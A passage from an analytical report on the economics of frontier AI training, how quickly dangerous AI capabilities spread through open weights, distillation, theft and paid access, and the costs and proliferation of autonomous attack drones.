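It isn't clear whether that prediction is on course. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the cost of the most expensive known training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars, based on hardware wear and energy rather than rent. At 2.4 times a year, it would have risen about eighteenfold. Growth may have slowed, or the most expensive runs may be missing from the data.

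The second explanation is quite likely. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that it had only limited data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for a closed frontier model released in 2026. Exact prices quoted for training the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google are guesses.

Company accounts now give a better idea of the cost than estimates for individual models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its finances in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That is more than OpenAI spent on research computing in the whole of 2024.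 If final training runs took a tenth of the money, as they did at OpenAI, they cost Anthropic about $600 million over the six months, but the filing doesn't give that split.

Spending is still growing fast. Anthropic's computing costs were nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. These sums include the cost of running models for customers, a task that used about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

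### Data centres, electricity and chips

A data centre that supplies a gigawatt of power to its computers costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The estimate is for a typical site that a large American cloud company owns and fills with recent NVIDIA servers. Epoch AI's directory of frontier data centres puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so at these prices the capacity it rents from other companies would cost some $70–80 billion to build.

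Electricity is a small part of the price of a frontier AI system, but waiting for enough of it can greatly delay construction. Based on Berg and Ho's figures for server power use, 195,000 H100s would need roughly 270 megawatts. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Gemini Ultra needed 35 megawatts. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, while power plants of more than three gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build. They think a government in a hurry could avoid most of that delay by taking over capacity that power companies were already planning, which most companies and small states could not do.

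Chips are scarce as well as expensive. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% in 2026. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) observed that even record investment was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that in October Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

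Developers therefore reserve computing capacity long before they need it. Anthropic says it buys 12 to 18 months ahead, and some of its contracts run into the 2030s. Estimates of its total commitments range from $518 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the estimates differ because they count different contracts and the company blacked out its own total. Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* cites a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a developer could go bankrupt if it overestimates its growth by a single year.

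A newcomer would have to take the same risk without Anthropic's revenue, and wait behind customers who have already signed contracts. But scarcity doesn't make a single training run impossible. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of them. Finishing a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take little more than 1% of the total. A buyer with enough money can outbid ordinary commercial customers for chips, but there is no comparable market for enriched uranium.

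### Companies are outspending national programmes

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated what the United States could achieve if it treated AI like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. NASA's budget at its peak was about 0.8% of US GDP. The same share today would be about $244 billion a year, twice the equivalent for the Manhattan Project. They calculated that spending on this scale, with the country's AI chips pooled in one project, could produce a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the size of Grok 3's. The project would need the equivalent of 27 million H100s and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average.

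Companies already spend more than that. Fitzgerald's tally of their forecasts for capital spending in 2026, most of it on data centres and chips, puts Amazon at $220 billion, Google at $195–205 billion, Microsoft at $170 billion and Meta at $135–145 billion. The total is about three times Apollo and six times the Manhattan Project. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone.

| Spending | Dollars a year |
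|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 forecast | $720–740 billion |
| Apollo programme at its peak, as a share of recent US GDP | $244 billion |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, as a share of recent US GDP | $122 billion |
| All nine nuclear arsenals, 2025 | $119 billion |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2026 plan | About $50 billion |
| Anthropic's computing power, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | About $40 billion |
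| North Korea's nuclear arsenal, 2025 | $0.7 billion |
| Z.ai's research computing, July 2024 to June 2025 | $0.2 billion |

The run that Berg and Ho described may not happen soon. The four companies compete with one another, and much of their hardware is used to serve cloud customers or select social media content. A government could make them share their chips, and Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest American project four to five times as much computing power. But they caution that a national project might only happen in a war that cut off the supply of chips, and that a developer that wants a much larger run has to test its methods at intermediate sizes first, which takes time.

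Very few governments could use that power, because most have no large AI companies to pool. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that an Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers found most were privately owned. Even China's six leading AI firms bring in only about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The Chinese state could make up the difference, but few other states could.

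A single large training run costs much less than staying at the frontier. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs $0.9 billion, which is less than Israel spends on its nuclear arsenal in a year and somewhat more than North Korea spends on its own. Dozens of governments could pay for one if a cloud company would rent them the chips. But the resulting model would be roughly the size of the leading models in early 2025. To keep up with OpenAI or Anthropic, a government would have to spend $40–50 billion a year and increase that amount every year.

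Companies can bear this cost partly because they have customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had operating costs of about $17 billion and revenue of $16.3 billion, for an operating loss of $0.7 billion. A government that built an equally good model purely as a weapon would have nothing to sell, so taxpayers would have to cover the full cost.

Lenders also help fund frontier AI. The Hindustan Times describes a deal in which a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. Investors have no similar reason to finance an armed group, or a ministry whose model will never earn money.

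Most states therefore can't afford to build frontier AI, but a few companies can. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. Even SpaceXAI had three times as many as the largest run in the first table would need. As with nuclear weapons, only a handful of organisations can pay, but for AI they are companies rather than governments. A government that wants the best AI for its armed forces will usually have to buy it from a company or take control of one.

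The number of organisations at the frontier has always been small. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted the notable models each year that used more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run. The historical median is three a year, and the study's central projection for 2030 is 11. It also projects that the largest cluster of chips will cost about $200 billion that year. Many more developers will pass any fixed compute threshold. The study projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

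How long the frontier stays this exclusive depends on how long the leaders can keep raising their spending. Epoch AI estimated in May that investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP. At some point OpenAI and Anthropic will be using so much of the world's computing power that they can't add more any faster than chip supply grows. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power every year after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The large cloud companies were already on course to be spending more on data centres and equipment by the end of 2026 than their businesses bring in. If investment levelled off but chips kept improving as they have in the past, the same money would buy about 30% more computing power each year, and more governments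 and companies could afford to catch up.

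## How long does the cost barrier last once a capability exists?

Once a leading developer builds an AI system with a dangerous capability, the cost of training a similar one probably falls a hundredfold within two to five years. Most groups won't have to wait that long, because companies publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best. After about six months, the cost barrier depends less on the cost of training than on which models companies release and how well they guard the others.

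### Why the frontier gets dearer while old capabilities get cheaper

The price of a capability depends on how many operations a dollar buys and on how much a developer can achieve with them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the number of operations per dollar "hardware price performance". Algorithmic efficiency is the performance that a developer gets from a given number of operations. They combine the two in one formula:

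p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the investment in training compute in dollars, fₕ converts it into operations, and fₐ converts the operations into performance, p. Over time, better chips increase the number of operations a dollar buys, and better training methods increase the performance that a given number of operations produces.

It therefore costs less each year to reach a given level of performance. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because it lets more actors train models at that level. A given sum also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. Leading developers benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone, and use it to reach new levels of performance.

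The cost of matching an existing AI capability can fall quickly. Training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing power in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which implies a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

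Frontier models have become more expensive over the same period because the leaders keep raising their spending. Suppose the price of a fixed capability falls sixfold each year, while the cost of the largest training run grows 2.4-fold, the rate Cottier and colleagues found. In two years, matching a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $14 million. By then the leaders would be spending $2.9 billion to train a model that would cost more than $100 billion with today's chips and methods.

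A developer with a fixed budget would improve every year but still fall further behind the leaders. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year for the largest models. Larger investments account for a factor of 2.5, so a developer that never raised its budget would gain only a factor of four. Each year it would make about as much progress as the leaders make in seven months, and so fall another five months behind.

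Falling behind the best models doesn't matter much to a group that only wants advice on growing a pathogen. But a group trying to break into a well-defended network may do worse each year even as its own model improves, because the defenders can use better models to find the flaws first.

The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Spending more barely improves such a program, so everyone else catches up. Recognising a common type of vehicle from a drone may be a task like this, but planning a campaign against an intelligent opponent probably isn't.

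Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that some developers learn about better methods later than others, which the basic version of this model leaves out. OpenAI published details of the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. When developers withhold these details, outsiders have to wait for leaks, hire people who know the methods, or rediscover them, so their costs fall more slowly than the leaders' do.

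### How fast the price falls

If the price of a fixed capability falls by the same factor every year, its cost after t years is:

cost(t) = cost(0) ÷ rᵗ

Here cost(0) is the price when someone first reaches the capability, and r is the factor by which that price falls each year. An actor with a budget of B can afford the capability after ln(cost(0) ÷ B) ÷ ln r years.

The cost of a capability would fall from $500 million to $5 million in 4.2 years if it dropped by a factor of 3 each year, in 2.6 years if the factor were 6, and in 1.7 years if it were 16. A group with $15 million, the sum Aum Shinrikyo reportedly had for a nuclear weapon, could afford the capability after 3.2 years at the slowest of these rates and 1.3 years at the fastest.

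Researchers disagree widely about r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. But the study measured only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

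*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tries to include the later stages by working backwards from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and gets a factor of about 3.5. One input comes from only two families of models, so the result may not hold for others.

Higher estimates come from more recent models. *From AGI to ASI* cites a 2025 estimate of about 6, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that reached similar capability at different dates. The median result is about 10, but results range from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 from several earlier studies.

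| Source | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.4×) | 4.7 years (2.5 to 7.9) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 3.7 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| *From AGI to ASI* | About 6× | 2.6 years |
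| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 10× (2× to 400×) | 2 years (0.8 to 6.6) |
| Barnett | 3× to 60× | 1.1 to 4.2 years |

Two comparisons show why the estimates differ so much. Both use the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 after about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 after less than a sixth as much. This implies that the training compute needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year, and somewhat more because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

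The other comparison gives a far higher rate. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and less than six months later Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 with about an eleventh of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall more than a hundredfold in a year. But Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative. A later model can also score well partly by training on a leading model's outputs or by being prepared for well-known tests, so the comparison should not be read as a measure of better methods alone.

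The table counts operations, so it leaves out changes in the price of computing. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the number of operations a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that would make the cost fall a hundredfold in 3.1 years instead of 4.2. But the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in 2026. If it kept rising at that rate, the same fall would take about five and a half years.

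The formula also covers only the price of the final training run. A new developer has to pay for experiments and staff too, and salaries don't fall sixfold a year. And r could drop as researchers use up the easier improvements, or rise sharply if AI systems take over AI research, which Barnett considers one of the main dangers.

### Choussat's argument that proliferation is the default

*AI and Cheap Weapons* (2025), by Felix Choussat, argues that these falling prices will spread weapons unless governments intervene heavily. Choussat researches the geopolitics of AI at the Center for AI Safety, according to his AI Frontiers profile.

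Choussat thinks cryptography is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. Governments dominated code-making until the 1970s, partly because it needed special machines or mainframe computers that cost millions of dollars. Each of the US Navy's code-breaking machines in 1943 cost $50,000, or about $1 million today. Academics then rediscovered and published methods that the American and British governments had kept secret. Government control collapsed in the 1990s, once ordinary people had computers fast enough to run those methods.

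Like strong cryptography, AI models are expensive to design and easy to copy. Choussat thinks losing control of cryptography did little harm because it mostly protects people, but he expects AI to be at least as useful to attackers as to defenders.

His main example is an AI system that gives scientific advice as good as a human expert's, including advice on biological weapons. To estimate what it would cost to train, he starts from an upper bound of 10³⁵ FLOP, almost five billion times the training compute of GPT-4. The bound comes from a method that researchers at Epoch AI published in 2023.

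In this method, a hypothetical judge has to tell whether a human or a model wrote a text. The better the model, the more text the judge has to read. Choussat compares this to detecting a biased coin. It takes about nine flips to be fairly sure that a coin is unfair if it lands on heads 90% of the time, but more than 16,000 if it does so 51% of the time. Researchers know roughly how a model's predictions of text improve with training compute, so they can estimate how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing the judge couldn't identify even after reading an entire scientific paper. Such a model could write papers that pass as human.

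Choussat assumes that a dollar buys about three times as much effective compute each year until progress slows around 2040. He concludes that a leading company could afford to train this system by the early 2030s, and that training it would cost less than $10 million by the end of that decade.

These figures don't hold for the full 10³⁵ FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour, that many operations would cost about $190 quadrillion today, more than a thousand times the world's annual economic output. Choussat estimates that better hardware can yield a total gain of at most about 250-fold, and better algorithms at most 10,000-fold. With both, the run would still cost about $75 billion. His forecast therefore works only if an expert AI scientist needs far less compute than 10³⁵ FLOP, which he thinks is likely because human scientists don't have to read billions of papers to write one.

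The evidence since then supports him on this point. Grok 4 has the largest estimated training run among the models Epoch AI scored, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a 200-millionth of the 10³⁵ FLOP bound. Nobody could have afforded a run near that bound. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion to coding and to "agentic" tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. GPT-5 also scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with only about three times the compute, so most of that improvement must have come from something other than larger training runs.

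None of this disproves an upper bound, since a model can always turn out to need less compute, but it does mean that the bound is almost no help in predicting when a dangerous capability will arrive or become cheap. Epoch AI warned that forecasts based on the method were not its authors' overall view. Some biological tools also need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues point out that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. On the other hand, writing a paper that passes as human is a different task from enabling a beginner to grow anthrax.

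Choussat also argues that cheaper training makes theft easier. A government can help guard every organisation able to train a dangerous model if there are only two or three, but if hundreds of start-ups can do it, a thief only has to find the one with the worst security.

He does see a chance to prevent this. The largest investors reach new capabilities first, so for a time few others can afford a dangerous one. Governments could use that time to learn whether the capability favours attackers, and could extend it by protecting model weights and slowing the spread of new methods.

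One reader of the essay objected that a country with a superintelligent system could use it to improve its own security and sabotage everyone else's projects. Choussat answered that this would be an enormous government intervention, and that he was describing what happens without one. That is a fair defence of his wording, but it weakens the claim, because proliferation could be the default and still be unlikely if governments are likely to intervene.

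The same reader suggested that the United States and China might agree to keep such systems to themselves. Choussat thinks this is quite likely, because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons even though, in his view, they were further apart than the United States and China are now. He is less sure that officials would understand the danger in time.

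Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how such an agreement could work. States would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let each other check compliance. He thinks it helps that a few factories make nearly all advanced chips.

But falling costs would undermine a fixed threshold too. If r is 6, then two years from now a developer that stays just under the limit could achieve what would take 36 times as much compute today. Barnett therefore expects that governments would also have to restrict research into better methods if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Such restrictions are much harder to verify than a ban on large data centres, because a few researchers can develop better methods without a building that is visible to satellites.

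### Open-weight models

If a company gives away a finished model, others can use it without waiting for training to become cheap. Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six under a stricter rule that required the open model to have the higher score outright.

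Other tests give similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) finds that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, though the best closed model was well ahead of both by then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

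This is a much shorter wait than differences in spending would suggest. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, spent about 1/23 as much as OpenAI on research computing. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, a developer with that budget should be about 16 months behind. Z.ai probably makes up some of the difference by using ideas that others have already paid to test.

Part of the difference may also not be real. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder at improving public scores. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so those models don't count towards the closed frontier. The real lag is therefore probably longer than four months, and it may be considerably longer for the most dangerous capabilities, which companies have the most reason to hold back.

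Still, the practical gap has narrowed. Cloutier and colleagues claim that no one used DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They say the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

Anyone who downloads such a model must still pay to run it. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs but running it takes only a few, and that the weights of the top open models total about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard servers with eight H100s each could hold the weights. At about $45,000 each, the 16 GPUs would cost about $720,000. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost less than $800 a day.

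A criminal gang or an armed group could easily afford that. A group that wanted thousands of copies working at once would need thousands of times the hardware, and would compete with ordinary businesses for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for model output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Running many copies may therefore remain expensive even after access to the capability becomes cheap, much as with drones.

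Running a model of a given quality is also getting cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that better algorithms alone cut the price of running open-weight models about 3.2-fold a year at a fixed score on a test of difficult science questions. Actual prices for a fixed capability have fallen faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the score, because hardware and competition also push them down.

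Skilled people also cost money. Somebody has to set up the servers, remove the model's safeguards, and notice when its answers are wrong. A software engineer could do the first two, but spotting a mistake in advice about a pathogen takes someone who knows a lot of biology.

The supply of open-weight models also depends on a few companies continuing to release them. If Moonshot, Z.ai and their competitors stopped, or if the Chinese government told them to, outsiders would have to use older models or train their own. That might not delay a well-funded group for long. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final training run for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $11 million, though Moonshot will have spent far more developing it.

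### Distillation

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, competitors can copy some of the model's skill through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. They then don't have to work out for themselves what a good answer looks like, which is often the expensive part.

Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic competes with MiniMax, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind the accusation. But even if the accusation is entirely right, MiniMax's models were still expensive to develop. The company spent $141 million on research computing in a year, which is more than almost any armed group could afford.

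A smaller group could distil more cheaply by starting from an open-weight model and copying one skill. It would have to pay for the answers, the chips to train on them, and people who know how to do it. It would also need many accounts that the developer didn't connect to each other.

The stronger model's refusals limit what a group could copy this way. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, there is no answer to train on. Harmless answers can still improve a copy's general reasoning, which the group could then apply to a weapon. But the group would have to find another source for any knowledge the stronger model never reveals.

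Developers also distil their own models to make them cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times as much compute in training can make a model about ten times cheaper to run. The developer pays for the extra training once, and everyone who uses the model benefits from the lower running cost. With an open-weight model, that includes people the developer would never have sold to.

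### Stolen weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities and can remove its safeguards. RAND has proposed five levels of security to prevent this, ranging from one that can keep out amateurs to one that could withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Choussat doubts that a private company could reach the highest level without a government's help, since it has no intelligence service to tell it what foreign spies can do.

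Weights are hard to guard because many researchers use them every day and the chips must hold them unencrypted while the model runs. Barnett adds that ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. Employees could take a copy more easily than outsiders could.

A theft also can't be undone. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model under licence, and within a week somebody had posted it on the message board 4chan for anyone to download. Choussat thinks a stolen weapon-capable model could spread the same way, even if the thief were a government. He cites a method for breaking into Windows computers that hackers stole from the US National Security Agency and published in 2017. The agency had a month to help Microsoft prepare a fix, but Russian hackers still used the method in an attack that caused more than $10 billion of damage.

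Barnett argues that a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model it had trained. With nuclear weapons, inspectors can at least count warheads as engineers take them apart.

A thief would need the same hardware and skill to use a stolen model as someone who downloaded an open-weight one. The theft itself would probably be the most expensive part, at least if the company were well protected. That favours states, but a gang that bribed the right employee might spend very little.

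The benefit of stealing a model also shrinks quickly. If open-weight models are four to six months behind, a stolen copy of a publicly available model stays better than the free alternatives for roughly that long. A model its developer has withheld from the public is a more attractive target, because it may be much further ahead and nobody else has had time to prepare for it.

### Paid access

The cheapest way to use a frontier model is to pay the company that runs it, because the customer doesn't need to buy chips or hire engineers. A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop can be available for the price of a subscription, so the cost barrier to this kind of access disappears on the day of release.

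Pilz and colleagues explain that a developer who sells access to a model through its own servers can charge for use, build in safeguards and see what customers are doing, but gives up all of this when it publishes the weights. While the model is available only through those servers, the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Someone planning an attack would have to hide their purpose, perhaps by splitting the work into innocent-looking questions, and would risk leaving records that the police could use.

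In 2026, some developers limited the cyber functions of their most capable models to selected users. Other customers could buy the model but not those functions. While such a limit holds, an actor needs the developer's permission, which money alone won't secure, so a rich criminal gang has less chance of access than a small software company that defends hospitals.

This kind of barrier could restrict a capability to trusted users, but not to states. The companies choose the users, many of whom are other companies. A foreign government may be excluded along with criminals, which gives it a reason to steal the model or build its own.

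A limit on access also lasts only until somebody releases an open-weight model with the same capabilities. Based on the current lag on cyber tasks, that may take as little as four to seven months, or longer if the restricted model is well ahead of any model on sale. Defenders can do a lot in that time, because a model that finds software flaws can also help fix them. They may not have the same opportunity in biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

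## What do autonomous drones cost, and who has them?

An attack drone that can steer itself onto a target costs about $440 in Ukraine, so almost any armed group could afford a few. Hundreds of non-state groups have attacked with drones, but there is no well-documented case of such a group using a drone that picked its own targets. Cost is a serious barrier only for someone who wants a very large number of drones, and even then factories may be harder to get than money.

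### The parts of the price

The price of an armed drone covers the airframe, the warhead, the onboard computer and its software, and the communications link. An organisation is also needed to design the drones, build them and train people to use them. The computer and software, which make a drone an AI weapon, are among the cheaper parts.

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot steers using live video from its camera. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* puts the price at around $400. The Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy sells one with an autonomy module for 18,500 hryvnias, or about $440, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*.

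Once the pilot has flown the drone towards the target and marked it, the module, called TFL-1, locks on and flies the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the radio link. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* says that the module covers the last 400 to 500 metres. The $100 in that headline is very little for a weapon, though it would be nearly a quarter of the drone's price. The Fourth Law, the company that makes the module, says it adds only about 10%.

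The software is cheap partly because developers build on publicly available AI models. They retrain these models on combat footage, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, which summarises a report by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS. Bondar found that self-guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

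A $400 drone with a 15% success rate costs about $2,700 per hit, while a $440 drone with a 75% success rate costs about $590. The Fourth Law claims a smaller improvement in the hit rate, by a factor of two to four, which would put the cost per hit at $730 to $1,500. Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data, and the company has an obvious interest in a high figure. But the module would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate by only a quarter.

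The pilot of a drone with this module still selects the target, so the drone is not yet an autonomous weapon. The same camera and computer could in principle search for targets too, so making the drone autonomous would mostly require new software. Russell therefore wants manufacturers to build remotely piloted weapons with no connection between the processor and the firing circuit.

The software for that last step is harder to get right than the software for homing in. A Ukrainian company called Saker developed a program that recognises armoured vehicles. It doesn't have to tell Ukrainian tanks from Russian ones, many of which are the same model, because a pilot decides where the drone flies. An autonomous version would have to, unless its owner didn't care whom it hit. A terrorist group attacking a crowd might not care, so it could make do with worse software than an army would need.

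Autonomy can also save money on communications. Both sides in Ukraine now fly some drones on a long, thin optical fibre, which nobody can jam. Ukraine's army received 374,000 of these drones in 2025, according to *Ministry of Defense allows adjustment of contract prices for fiber-optic drones* (2026), and component prices fluctuated so much that the ministry let suppliers adjust their contract prices. A drone that guides itself over the last stretch of its flight doesn't need fibre for that stretch.

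Published drone prices rarely list the warhead separately. Armed groups fit their drones with ordinary munitions or homemade explosives, so their warheads may cost little.

The cost of the organisation that develops and makes the drones is the easiest to overlook. A manufacturer interviewed by vctr.media said that bringing one product to market can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions, and that the price of successful products has to cover the failures. Ukraine can sell a drone for $400 because it makes so many. The United States plans to spend $1 billion on 200,000 drones by 2027, or $5,000 each, according to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*. The American drones may be better, but a group without Ukraine's suppliers would probably pay more than Ukraine's prices.

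| Weapon | Price each | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | About $400 | Flies it all the way |
| FPV drone with an autonomy module | About $440 | Flies it close and picks the target |
| Chinese quadcopter with a thermal camera (DJI Matrice 4T) | About $4,200–4,300 | Flies it, usually to scout |
| Shahed-136 long-range attack drone | About $35,000 | Sets the destination before launch |
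| Large armed drone such as the American Reaper | Millions of dollars | Flies it remotely, with a crew |

The quadcopter's price comes from Ukrainian government contracts reported in *The Defense Procurement Agency contracted 41,000 Chinese drones*. The Shahed and Reaper figures come from The Week. Price is a poor guide to autonomy, since the $440 quadcopter does more of its own targeting than the Reaper, which costs thousands of times as much. The extra money buys range, endurance, better sensors and a heavier load.

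### Which weapons are within whose reach

*Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (O'Neill et al., 2024), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts autonomous weapons into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Who can get them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvised ("minimum viable product") | Hobby drones with open-source image recognition | Individuals, armed groups and poor states | Attack a few familiar types of target; fragile, and limited in effect unless used in large numbers |
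| Military off-the-shelf | Israel's Harpy, Turkey's Kargu, China's Blowfish A2 | Most states, and armed groups with enough money or a sponsor | Search an area or attack as a group, with more reliable hardware |
| High-end ("boutique") | The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, China's FH-97A | The richest states | Fly with crewed fighters or break through strong air defences |

Home-made cat flaps are some of the best evidence for the improvised tier. Several cat owners have built flaps that stay locked when a camera detects the cat carrying prey. One used YOLO, a free object-recognition program, and another learned to code for the project. O'Neill et al. argue that Islamic State could have built a similar program to recognise tanks in the Iraqi city of Mosul, though it isn't known to have tried. The only tanks there were M1A1s and T-72s, so a program that recognised those two types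 would have been enough.

A homemade autonomous weapon that makes a mistake may kill the people who launched it, so a group has good reason to keep a pilot in control. O'Neill et al. also point out that an artillery barrage can be as effective as a swarm, and armies already own the artillery. They think weaker forces, which have fewer alternatives, have more reason to take the risk.

The Harpy, a decades-old weapon in the middle tier, selects and attacks radars by itself, matching their signals to a list of targets. It uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. Israel, Azerbaijan, China, India, South Korea and Turkey have it. Other weapons in this tier may be less autonomous than their makers claim. Kalashnikov says that Russia's Lancet can find and hit a target alone, and a captured one contained an NVIDIA computer suited to processing video, but footage from Ukraine shows people guiding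 it.

Manufacturers often require an operator to approve each attack. O'Neill et al. warn that a skilled buyer might remove that requirement or build a copy without it, though a copy would probably be cruder.

Cost does confine the high-end tier to states. These aircraft need stealthy airframes and sensors that work together across a network, and the few countries that can make them don't want to share. Russia would like such aircraft, but O'Neill et al. doubt that it can build them under sanctions. Only this tier fits the original comparison with nuclear weapons. Armed groups have little use for it, and the damage they have done with drones has come from the two cheaper tiers.

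### How many armed groups have drones

The most often quoted estimate is that 65 groups, including criminal, insurgent and terrorist organisations, were able to obtain drones, armed or unarmed. The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) takes this estimate from two researchers, Chávez and Swed. The report is by the UN's counter-terrorism office (UNOCT) and Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones. In 2020, a UN expert had put the number at 20 or more.

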